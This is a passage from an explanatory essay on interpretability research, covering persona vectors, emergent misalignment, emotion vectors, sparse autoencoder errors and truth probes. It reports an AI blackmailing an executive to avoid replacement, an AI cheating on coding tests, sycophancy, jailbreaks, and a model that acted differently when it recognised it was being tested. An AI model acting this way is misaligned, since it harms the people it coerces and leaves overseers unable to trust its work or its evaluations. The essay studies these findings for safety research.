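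This is what we would expect if many behaviours depend on one variable. Training on bad code does not directly teach a model what to say about money. But if a more malicious character is more likely to write bad code, training can reduce its error by changing that one variable, which also changes everything else that depends on it. Training on good examples also reversed the change. Wang and colleagues found misaligned answers in 0.1% of samples after just 35 steps of training on secure code, and in 0.5% after the same amount of training on good health advice.

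A single variable is too simple to describe this misbehavior. Steering with the toxic persona latent made the model recommend breaking the law more often but did not increase its factual errors, while steering with a satire latent did produce factual errors. Models trained on different bad advice misbehaved in different ways, and none matched the effect of any one latent. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that misalignment varied across questions, even though the training shifted activations in similar ways on training prompts and test questions.

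The result extends beyond GPT-4o. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open models and raised misalignment to as much as 62% by steering a single feature. They searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found stories about villains and domination.

Nadaf tested whether the disposition exists before the bad training. He had Qwen2.5-14B write an answer, then fed the same answer back to it twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once as careful. Because the answer was identical both times, its wording could not explain the difference in activations, as it can with ordinary persona vectors. The differences overlapped heavily across the four subject areas he tested. Removing their shared directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers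 from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the shared directions to the original model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

The second experiment is more convincing. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour of giving bad advice, so it could hardly generalise from it. The model also did not show the difference that defines emergent misalignment, since it gave misaligned answers at least as often after training on the educational version of the code as after training on the insecure version.

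### The assistant axis

Companies train their chat models to play one character, a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for that character among the others a model can play. They instructed Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and computed a vector for each role from up to 1,200 answers.

Only 4 to 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among these role vectors. The most important direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to reviewers and consultants, and it ordered the roles almost identically in all three models. The default assistant was very near one end. The researchers therefore defined the assistant axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over the roles.

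Pushing a model away from the assistant end made it more likely to claim a human name or a birthplace. Pushing it towards that end made it more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round safety training) that tell the model to play a harmful character. In long simulated conversations, models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code but drifted away when users described emotional distress or pressed the models about their own nature.

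A model's position on the axis partly predicts harmful behaviour. In Qwen 3 32B, its correlation with the rate of harmful answers in the next turn was between 0.39 and 0.52, and a correlation of 0.5 explains only a quarter of the variation. For instance, the roles of angel and demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. The axis measures how far a model has moved from its usual character, but identifying the new character requires other directions.

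Lu and colleagues used the axis to build a safeguard that raises an activation's reading to a set minimum whenever it falls below it. If the minimum is 5 and the reading is 2, the safeguard adds 3 along the axis. In the two larger models, it reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four tests of ability. They chose the layers and the minimum by trying many combinations on these same tests, so the benefit might be smaller on other tests.

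### Desperate and calm

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used a similar method for emotions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, averaged the activations for each word, and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed directions that were prominent in emotionally neutral text.

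These vectors differed most along two directions, which resembled the two that psychologists use to describe human emotions, pleasantness and intensity. The directions correlated with human ratings at 0.81 for pleasantness and 0.66 for intensity. The researchers don't find this surprising, since the words themselves might show the same pattern.

The vectors' effects are more informative. The researchers asked Claude to choose between pairs of 64 activities and used its choices to rate each activity, as chess players are rated. Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, if Claude had chosen an activity over some alternative half the time, it would choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added.

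They also steered an early version of the model in a test in which an AI system at a fictional company learns that it will be replaced, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Each change was only 5% of the activation's typical size:

| Change | How often the model blackmailed the executive |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
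| Away from "calm" | 66% |

The same two vectors also affected a different kind of misconduct. When the model had to write code for tests it could not pass honestly, it cheated about 5% of the time with the "desperate" vector strongly subtracted and about 70% of the time with it strongly added. In one such case, the text showed no sign of desperation, so a reader could not have told from it why the model was cheating.

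Other emotions had less regular effects. Adding a little of the "angry" vector increased blackmail, but adding a lot reduced it, because the model told the whole company about the affair and so had nothing left to threaten to reveal. The "happy" and "sad" vectors both reduced blackmail, so an emotion's pleasantness alone does not predict its effect.

These vectors track the emotion that matters for the next few words, whoever is speaking, rather than a mood in the ordinary sense. A high reading for "desperate" might therefore belong to a character in a story Claude is writing. A different set of directions represents the other speaker's emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect a lasting emotional state, even when a speaker was hiding it. It did well on held-out examples of the dialogues they had made for it, but on ordinary documents its responses were weak and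 came on passages with little emotional content. If a lasting mood exists, they think the model may retrieve it from earlier text when needed or store it non-linearly.

### Character as evidence

The persona selection model would explain why so many behaviours change together. Marks and colleagues set it out, crediting the idea to many earlier writers. According to this model, a language model learns to imitate many different characters as it learns to predict text. Later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant, and each training example is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is.

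A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could produce emergent misalignment. Suppose the assistant is either helpful, with probability 99%, or malicious, with probability 1%. A helpful character slips a security hole into code once in 1,000 times, and a malicious one does it half the time. After one such example, the probability that the assistant is malicious is

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 83%.

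If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would write it, so the probability would stay at 1%. This fits the finding that asking for the insecure code in the training prompts prevents the broad misalignment. Real training is more complicated, and Marks and colleagues think describing it purely as updating on evidence is somewhat too strong.

The theory is hard to refute because its proponents can attribute strange behaviour to poor acting by the model. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, it answered no and then corrected itself. They suggest that the model was trying to portray a consistent character and failed. They also concede that current methods may find representations left over from early training more easily than new ones, which would make the evidence for the theory look stronger than it is.

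A high-level description based on character may not be enough to predict the system. Suppose that training rewards long conversations and the model learns to switch characters until one holds the user's attention. The system would then act to hold attention even though none of its characters has that goal. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message in which a coin toss decided between a task it tends to choose and a harmful one. Although it was writing the user's words, it gave a probability of 88% to the coin result that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. The version before assistant training usually gave the two results about equal chances. So the assistant's preferences can affect text it writes as someone else. Marks and colleagues leave open how much of the system's behaviour the character explains.

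### When steering goes the wrong way

Most of the results so far are averages, which can hide many failures. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven worked on average, but the effect varied greatly from one input to another and was often the opposite of the one intended. Steering worked better when the individual differences averaged to make a vector pointed in similar directions. Researchers can check this before relying on a vector, since an average can be computed even when the differences have little in common.

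*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes further problems with steering found in earlier work. Some behaviours barely respond to steering, strong steering damages the text, and a vector may stop working when the prompt differs from those used to compute it. These problems may arise partly because moving an activation in a straight line can take it to a region the model doesn't normally use.

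A trait and its opposite, such as altruism and selfishness, may need two separate directions instead of one. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B in strategic games and found that adding and subtracting the same vector had consistently unequal effects. Traits can also overlap. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" had a similarity of 0.60 (1 would mean the same direction), and steering towards nervousness also made the model somewhat more careless.

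### One word, several directions

The word for a trait can also cover several things that a model handles separately. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) distinguished two forms of sycophancy. If a user says that 18 − 12 = 5, a model can agree even if it can solve the problem correctly, and it can also call the user brilliant. The researchers computed directions for false agreement, for praise, and for agreement with users who are right.

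In Qwen3-30B, the direction for praise was nearly at right angles to the other two throughout the network. Steering towards praise did not make the model accept false claims, and steering towards false agreement did not make it praise people. A model trained not to flatter could therefore still agree with false claims.

The two kinds of agreement began with almost the same direction (a similarity of 0.99), but their directions had diverged by layer 25 (0.07). The main steering test is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than it seems, because the model already accepted every true claim and almost no false ones before steering. Adding a general tendency to agree could therefore only have increased false agreement, and subtracting it could only have reduced true agreement, which is the pattern the researchers observed. They also report that the effects remained after they removed the other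 directions, which is better evidence.

### Asking the model about itself

Psychologists often measure human character with questionnaires, and many researchers have given the same questionnaires to language models. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned questionnaire statements about four traits into practical situations and compared 25 models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour in those situations. The answers predicted behaviour poorly. A mismatch is sometimes reasonable, since a model can endorse considering other people's views in general but not when someone's view is harmful. However, models that scored higher than others on a trait in the questionnaires also often failed to show more of it in their behaviour.

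*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which models gave coherent personality profiles that did not predict their choices. It argues that self-reports and behaviour agree only under some conditions, and tests whether agreement depends on how specific the questions are and whether the model answers them in the same session. Persona vectors don't rely on self-reports, but researchers usually check them by using another model to score the text the first one produces. Those scores can reflect how the model talks rather than how it tends to act. In the games, the model's statements could differ from the strategy it played.

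### Controlling a trait and explaining it

Steering with a persona vector may change a model's behavior broadly without showing how the model produces that behavior. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) proposes that these vectors are "gateway features", which select among many later paths through the network. If so, steering should fail once a path has been selected, and explaining a particular malicious answer would mostly require understanding that path.

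Being able to control a trait with a vector doesn't by itself show how the model produces that trait. Braun and colleagues found that the vectors from their seven types of prompt often pointed in different directions, although none clearly worked better than the others, so they can't all be the one direction that the model itself uses for the trait. Nadaf tried to remove misalignment from a fine-tuned model by editing its weights in three ways, but the misalignment survived each time. After the most precise edit, about 97% of the activity that carried it had formed again in the directions he had cleared.

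Control is enough for some purposes. A company that wants fewer harmful answers can keep a model near the assistant end of its axis without knowing how the model produces them. But predicting what a model will do in a new situation requires some understanding of how it produces its behavior. Adding the "desperate" vector made Claude blackmail more often in one test and cheat more often in another, and we don't know the steps between the vector and the decision in either case. Further training could change those steps while leaving the vector in place, and the same reading would then no longer indicate the same risk.

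## How much does a high-level description leave out?

Every high-level description omits detail. The temperature of a gas does not specify how any one molecule moves, but that detail rarely affects what people want to predict. Sceptics doubt that the details of a large neural network can be omitted so safely. Training rewards a network for better predictions, not for being orderly, so a rule that helps with one text in a million can survive if the network has room for it. A large network could therefore accumulate many narrow rules, and a short description would always omit some that matter.

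If this is right, even the best descriptions should leave out something that affects the network's behaviour, and researchers looking for a simple method should often find a collection of special cases instead.

### What a dictionary fails to rebuild

The part a description leaves out is easiest to measure for a sparse autoencoder (SAE), because an SAE rebuilds each activation, and its error is the difference between the original and the rebuilt version. The French recipe from the first section has activation (4.6, 2.8). A dictionary that contained the direction for French but not the one for food would rebuild it as (3, 4), leaving an error of (1.6, −1.2).

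Researchers test how much such errors matter by putting the rebuilt activations back into the model and measuring how much worse it predicts text. In 2024, Leo Gao and others at OpenAI did this to GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million latents. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Larger SAEs made smaller errors, but the improvement seemed to level off before the error reached zero.

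Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked what this remainder consists of. (Their "dark matter" is whatever an SAE fails to rebuild, while Olah's is the mass of very rare features.) If it consists of features that the dictionary has not learned yet, a bigger dictionary should fix the problem. A missing feature also leaves a recognisable trace. In the recipe, the error is the food direction multiplied by its strength, so one can calculate it exactly by taking weighted sums of the activation's entries. The researchers therefore looked for the weighted sums that best predicted the error, and split each activation x into three parts:

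x = SAE's version + linear error + nonlinear error.

The linear error is the part of an SAE's error that the weighted sums predict, and the nonlinear error is the rest. For SAEs on Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and on Llama 3.1 8B, the weighted sums explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE.

The two kinds of error behaved differently in the middle layers of Gemma:

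| | Linear error | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|
| As the dictionary grows | Shrinks | Stays about the same |
| Share that a new SAE trained on this error fails to explain | 54% | 59% |
| Harm to the model's predictions | About in proportion to its size | About in proportion to its size |

The latents of the SAE trained on nonlinear error were also somewhat harder to label. Engels and colleagues conclude that the nonlinear error probably contains fewer unlearned features, so larger dictionaries may never remove it. When they used a better method of choosing latents for each activation, the total error fell slightly but the nonlinear part barely changed.

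The evidence that some error will always remain has limits. In other layers, the nonlinear error seemed to shrink somewhat as the dictionary grew, and the claim that it stays constant at larger sizes is an extrapolation. The error also fell when the SAE could use more latents at once, so part of it comes from keeping the description of each activation short.

Newer dictionaries have not solved the problem. The SAEs in this study already used newer designs. Transcoders reproduce what a layer of neurons computes instead of copying an activation, and crosscoders share one dictionary between several layers. According to Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, both have strengths and weaknesses similar to those of SAEs. The replacement model used in circuit tracing, which is built from transcoders, predicted the same next word as the original model on only half of a fairly hard set of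 prompts.

Nanda and his team also complain that nobody knows how to interpret the error figure. Zero error would be ideal but is unrealistic, and it is unclear how much error is acceptable. The share of an activation that a description covers is a poor guide to how much that share matters. The J-space, for example, is small but influential.

### A sum without an algorithm

SAE errors show that a description is incomplete, but the network itself may still be orderly. Showing that it is disorderly requires a task with a known tidy solution. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) uses arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68, which a language model might solve by a general method, like the one taught in school, or by recalling memorised answers.

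The researchers studied four models, including Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. To find the components that do arithmetic, they replaced each component's output with its output on a different arithmetic problem and measured how the answer's probability changed. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operation together at the last position, and neurons in the second half of the network then produce the answer. This circuit kept 96% of the model's performance when the researchers set everything outside it to average values. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for the final stage.

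Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when, for example, the first number is even. Suppose that, for 226 − 68, the 150 to 180 neuron is active along with one that raises the scores of numbers from 140 to 160 and one that raises the scores of numbers ending in 8. All three raise the score of only one number, 158, although none of them computes the exact answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and their automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such pattern.

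People who search thousands of neurons for patterns will find some by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Because a standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons, it found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotional situations in the photographs. Méloux and colleagues see the same danger in interpretability and want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives.

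The heuristics do well on such a test. When Nikankin and colleagues removed the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, and it usually fell more on sums that fitted the heuristic than on others. They could also use the numbers in a sum to predict which neurons the answer depended on. Removing those neurons lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons for heuristics that did not apply.

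More heuristic neurons applied to the sums the model got wrong than to those it got right, although the researchers had expected it to fail where too few heuristics applied. On the sums it got wrong, however, the neurons together gave the correct answer slightly less support. A list of the heuristics that apply to a sum therefore isn't enough to predict whether the model will get it right. That also depends on how strongly each neuron responds and how much it supports the answer.

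### Is the patchwork really disorderly?

Researchers have found networks using tidier methods for similar tasks. Small networks trained only on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, learn recognisable mathematical algorithms. Other researchers have found that language models fine-tuned on arithmetic add numbers using features that repeat at regular intervals, such as every ten. Nikankin and colleagues accept these findings, but doubt that the small networks are a good guide to large ones and think the repeating features are only part of the mechanism.

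The disagreement may be partly about the level of description. Ten neurons that each favour results with a different last digit can be described as ten heuristics, but together they represent one variable, the last digit. Similarly, several neurons that favour overlapping ranges give a rough estimate of the result. The last digit and the rough estimate resemble the two groups of addition features that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Nikankin and colleagues defined the types of heuristic themselves, and they acknowledge that this may impose human abstractions on a model.

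A description can also work if it covers the steps of a computation but not the heuristics within each step. For example, when researchers swapped the intermediate results of a sum in Claude's J-space, the answer changed accordingly. Each step might be a collection of heuristics, but the description still holds as long as each step nearly always produces the right number, and it breaks down where the heuristics fail.

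### Orbits without gravity

A network can also predict well without using the explanation that people would give. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets. Newton explained these paths by a force between two bodies that is proportional to

m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter.

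To test whether the model had learned anything like this, the researchers used an "inductive bias probe". They gave the model a little information about a new task and examined how it extrapolated. A model that had organised its knowledge around Newton's law should need only a few examples of forces to predict others correctly. This model predicted orbits very accurately but forces poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its force predictions, they got a nonsensical law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure persisted with a transformer the size of GPT-2 and 20 billion tokens of training data.

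This is good evidence against assuming that accurate predictions come from the right theory. It is weaker evidence against abstraction in general, since the model might be using a different abstraction. Kepler described each planet's path as an ellipse, with the sun at one focus, before Newton explained it by a force. An ellipse can be described with a few numbers, so a network that fitted ellipses would have a compact high-level description even if it did not represent gravity. Vafa and colleagues ask what the model's extrapolations tend towards, if not Newtonian mechanics.

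The choice of abstraction still matters in practice. A description based on ellipses might perfectly predict a network's behavior on ordinary orbits but be useless for a question about forces. In one study, models that did better on probes for underlying structure also did better after fine-tuning on new tasks that depended on the same structure.

### Fractured and entangled

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2025) suspect that ordinary training tends to produce fractured and entangled representations even when a tidy solution exists. A network with fractured representations handles one regularity in several separate pieces, and entanglement means that changing one thing also changes others that should be independent. The optimism in the title is the belief that representations improve as networks get larger.

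One experiment compared small networks that draw the same picture, some produced by an open-ended evolutionary search and others by ordinary training. The evolved networks were much more orderly inside, so good performance doesn't guarantee good internal organisation. But training a network to draw only one picture does little to teach it, say, that the two halves of a face usually change together. Language models are trained on text that combines the same concepts in many ways, which may favour reusing one representation of each concept.

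*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) explains that ordinary tests would miss such a problem because two networks can give the same outputs on all the usual data and still respond differently when someone intervenes on their internal variables. Interventions on large models have given mixed results. Single J-space swaps worked for countries, which would be hard to explain if the model's concepts of them were badly fractured. The swaps failed for number words, as one might expect if the model handled numbers in separate pieces, though the lens may have missed how the model represents numbers.

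### When the average hides the case that matters

Suppose a model has a million conversations and deceives the user in 100 of them. The description "this model is honest" is correct 99.99% of the time, but it fails in the cases that people using the description care about. A more detailed description of the other 999,900 conversations could raise the average score and still miss all 100.

SAE errors are also unevenly distributed. Engels and colleagues found that larger SAEs mostly make their biggest errors on the same words in the same contexts as smaller ones. If evidence of a rare behaviour lay in one of those contexts, a larger SAE might not reveal it. Nobody has shown that dangerous behaviour concentrates in those contexts, but a low average error is not evidence against it.

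A few failures may not matter to a company that only wants to reduce flattery, but someone who wants to rule out deception has to show that nothing left out of the description could cause it.

### How the laboratories responded

Google DeepMind's interpretability team now focuses on the parts of networks it can understand. Nanda and colleagues think networks have some legible structure, which accounts for the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of increasingly messy heuristics that also affect performance. They believe the field's successes came from studying the legible structure and that it has made little progress on the heuristics. They are willing to ignore the heuristics, or set an upper limit on how much they could matter, and accept an incomplete understanding.

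They changed direction largely because of disappointing results with SAEs. They had expected classifiers built from a few SAE latents to work better than other classifiers on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. SAEs were more useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) takes its main example of the pragmatic approach from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of tests, but it often recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector for this awareness, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. This simple method needed no complete account of the model, and Nanda emphasises that it worked better than more complex ones. However, the vector might also have contained something that encouraged misbehaviour. Nanda's team thinks this is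 unlikely but worth checking.

Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda now considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead" and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. But Nanda's team writes in its post that more ambitious goals might still succeed with time and investment, and that its picture of legible structure and messy heuristics was not decisive for the change.

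Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, argues for continuing ambitious interpretability research. He thinks a programmer who understands a bug can tell whether a fix will last better than one who just changes settings until the program works. He thinks understanding helps in the same way when judging methods for making AI safe, especially since future systems may differ greatly from present ones.

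Gao also points to progress. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. His team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they did this by training new models with very few connections, and existing networks may not contain such simple circuits. Even in the new models, neurons chosen at random are much harder to understand than those in the published circuits. Gao adds that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests that researchers can devise.

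One commenter on the essay objects that models absorb so much of the world's detail that no person could understand one fully. Answering even one question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. Another commenter asks whether many small regions of data might each have a good explanation without any single explanation covering them all. Li and colleagues found a small case of this when they studied a logic puzzle in GPT-2, although they eventually found a description that covered the whole puzzle.

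According to Lindsey, Anthropic changed its priorities largely out of urgency. Researchers increasingly need to investigate real incidents of misbehaviour, which often requires knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted. They also worry that a model's written reasoning will become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers have also found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms.

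These decisions are evidence that complete decomposition is slow and that partial methods are already useful. They are much weaker evidence about whether clean abstractions exist, because a laboratory could give up on listing every mechanism and still find a few variables that predict a model well. Without the full list, though, researchers would lose the lower-level check on doubtful claims that Olah wanted. They would have to rely more on interventions and on predictions about unfamiliar inputs, which test only the cases that someone thinks to try.

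## Can a network be described as we describe people?

People routinely predict one another's behavior without knowing any neuroscience. If a colleague looks out of the window and picks up an umbrella, you assume she thinks it will rain and wants to stay dry. Philosophers call this folk psychology. The brain is a biological neural network with tens of billions of neurons, and folk psychology describes it using a few beliefs, desires and intentions. It is probably the most successful high-level description anyone has of a large neural network.

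The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for the strategy of treating a system as an agent, working out what it should believe and want given its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he observed that anyone can predict that a person will duck if you throw a brick at them, but nobody could make that prediction by tracing light from the brick to the eye and then signals through the nerves.

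Dennett thinks the intentional stance works because evolution and learning favour creatures whose behaviour makes sense. The brain needn't contain explicit rules of rational thought, just as a bird's wing needn't contain the principles of aerodynamics. If so, the stance should also work on machines shaped by similar pressures.

Dennett's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. In principle, about ten trillion of these cells could form a computer that plays chess. Someone who knows the rule can predict every cell perfectly, much as someone with a language model's weights can repeat every calculation. But someone who realises that the pattern is playing chess can predict its next move by working out the best one. This takes far less work, though the prediction will be wrong if the program plays badly.

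A chess machine has an obvious goal because somebody designed it to win. Developers train a language model first to predict text written by millions of people and then to be a helpful assistant, so it's much less clear what it would be rational for the model to do.

### A pattern with noise

To explain in what sense beliefs are real, Dennett printed six pictures of 900 dots each. The same program produced them all by alternating ten black dots with ten white dots and adding random error, at rates ranging from 1% to 50%. One can send such a picture dot by dot, which takes 900 bits, or send the rule and a list of the exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version.

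Information theory gives the shortest average length for the list of exceptions, if every dot is equally likely to be wrong:

| Share of dots that are wrong | Bits needed for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 33% | 823 |
| 50% | 900 |

If 50% of the dots are exceptions, the pattern is gone and the rule doesn't shorten the description at all. At 33%, the rule shortens an exact description only a little, but someone who ignores the exceptions and predicts the stripes will still be right two-thirds of the time.

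Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, betting on the next dot. Jones uses the stripes and expects to be wrong a third of the time. Brown has found some order in what Jones calls noise, and his more complicated rule is wrong only 5% of the time. But Jones's rule is easier to use, so he can place many more bets and may end up richer. For Dennett, both patterns are real, and the choice between them depends on how much mistakes cost and how much work one is willing to do.

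Dennett applies this to people too. Jones and Brown might interpret the same woman's beliefs and desires differently, agree about most of what she will do, and disagree about whether she will take her own life. He argues that even her death need not show whose interpretation was better, if both are wrong about equally often and nobody can find a pattern in their mistakes. This is awkward for AI safety because two descriptions of a model could predict its ordinary behaviour equally well and still disagree about what it will do in the situation that matters most.

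### Does a belief have to be a thing in the head?

Jerry Fodor defended higher-level descriptions in a 1974 paper on the "special sciences", meaning every science except basic physics. One of his examples was Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. Every payment is a physical event, but people can pay with coins, cheques or strings of shells, and no useful physical description covers all payments and nothing else. The law can therefore be true even though nobody can translate it into physics. Similarly, a law about what people do when they want something might hold for brains with very different wiring, and perhaps for machines. On this view, psychologists can look for such laws before neuroscience is complete.

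However, Fodor also held that beliefs are real structures in the brain, something like sentences in an inner language of thought. As Dennett describes Fodor's position, the untidy pattern in behaviour is evidence of a much cleaner pattern inside, which errors and distractions partly hide. Dennett thinks the pattern in behaviour could instead be the combined effect of many small processes, none of which contains it.

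Paul Churchland expects science to abandon the concept of belief. He regards folk psychology as a theory and grants that it predicts everyday behaviour very well. But in a 1981 paper he argued that it explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, learning or how someone hits a moving car with a snowball. He also argued that it has hardly changed since ancient Greece and doesn't fit with what other sciences have discovered. Alchemy had similar failings, and chemists replaced it rather than improving it. Churchland compares a sentence about what someone believes to a one-dimensional projection of a solid with four or five dimensions. Dennett replies that neuroscience may well predict more of the behaviour that folk psychology misses, but people will keep using folk psychology if the alternative is too laborious.

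Only Fodor's view implies that a belief is a clean abstraction, with a variable that researchers could find and change. If Dennett is right, someone can believe something even though no part of their brain holds that belief. Nobody can locate a person's belief that Paris is in France and edit it, so the success of folk psychology doesn't show that clean abstractions exist even for people.

People can change each other's beliefs from outside. Dennett points out that a "Free Lunch" sign will draw a bigger crowd to a restaurant in New York than to one in Tokyo, and that its meaning matters more than its typeface. Describing people in terms of beliefs therefore helps us predict the effects of interventions, at least those a person can read or hear. Putting a new fact in a language model's prompt is the same kind of intervention.

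### From the concept of war to a belief about war

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should look inside AI systems for attitudes as well as concepts. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, distinguishes three things. A concept, such as war, is neither true nor false. A proposition, such as "there is a war", is one or the other. An attitude, such as believing or wanting, is a relation to a proposition. A detector for the concept of war could respond in the same way to all of these states:

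| Attitude | Proposition |
|---|---|
| Belief | There is a war |
| Probability of 20% | A war will start this year |
| Supposition, for the sake of argument | There is a war |
| Goal | There is a war |
| Goal | There is no war |

Someone monitoring the system would want to react very differently to the last two. The same problem arises with bias, since a system may believe that banks often refuse loans to some group, or it may have this as a goal.

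Chalmers proposes "thought logging", which would record a system's most important attitudes as they change. In his example, the log of a chess program lists the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. A better log would add the reasons for each attitude and the mechanisms behind it. No log could be complete, because anyone who believes one thing arguably believes endlessly many others that follow from it.

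To avoid arguments about whether machines have minds, Chalmers uses "belief" and "goal" in a broad sense, in which even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a target. He partly concedes Churchland's point by accepting that researchers may have to replace these words with more precise ones, but he doubts that anyone can do without some notion of goals and models of the world.

Philosophers have proposed two main ways of determining what an internal state represents. One is to look at what causes it or correlates with it, and the other is to look at how the system uses it. Researchers who train probes rely on the first, and researchers who steer or ablate rely on the second. Chalmers thinks a good theory needs both, and he finds that each current method falls short:

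- **Editing facts.** Researchers have located the activations that lead a model to say the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and changed the model so that it says Rome. The edited model then also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it didn't answer "the Eiffel Tower". The method also handles only one chosen fact at a time.
- **Probes.** Jiahai Feng and colleagues built probes that find names and countries in a model's activations and then work out which belong together, so they can read off that Greg lives in Italy. Training a probe like this requires knowing which propositions are true, and nobody has a comparable list of a model's goals.
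- **Sparse autoencoders.** As with the red cube and the blue ball, a list of active concepts doesn't show how they combine. A latent for sycophancy may also be active because the model is flattering someone, whether or not it is representing flattery.
- **Written reasoning.** This already consists of propositions, and often includes goals and probabilities, but it can leave out or misstate what led to the answer.

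Anthropic's later natural language autoencoders can express the difference between fearing a war and wanting one, but a sentence about a goal would still need a separate test.

### Is there a direction for what a model believes?

The closest thing to a belief that researchers have found is a "truth direction", along which a linear probe can separate true statements from false ones. If a model had a single truth direction that worked for every subject, researchers could use it to check whether the model believed what it was saying. Early probes were very accurate on statements like those in their training data, but some failed on statements containing "not".

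*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) examined every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Each probe's score was the chance that it ranked a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect from layer 4. But between layers 4 and 10, the same probes scored about zero on sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", ranking false sentences above true ones almost every time.

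A probe that detected only whether the city and the country go together would fail in this way, because Paris and France go together and Paris and Australia don't, regardless of the rest of the sentence. By the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of sentence. A researcher who tested an early layer only on positive sentences would have thought the probe was detecting truth.

Probes did worse on harder statements. A probe trained on counts of two cities ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France") scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. When Poulis and colleagues asked the model whether a simple fact was correct, the best direction for the probe was also almost at right angles to the one for the statement alone. They didn't check whether the models could answer the harder questions themselves, so some of the low scores may come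 from questions the models couldn't answer.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues got better results with a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026). They tested five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others, so the model does represent something common to "Frodo carried the One Ring" and "A triangle has three sides".

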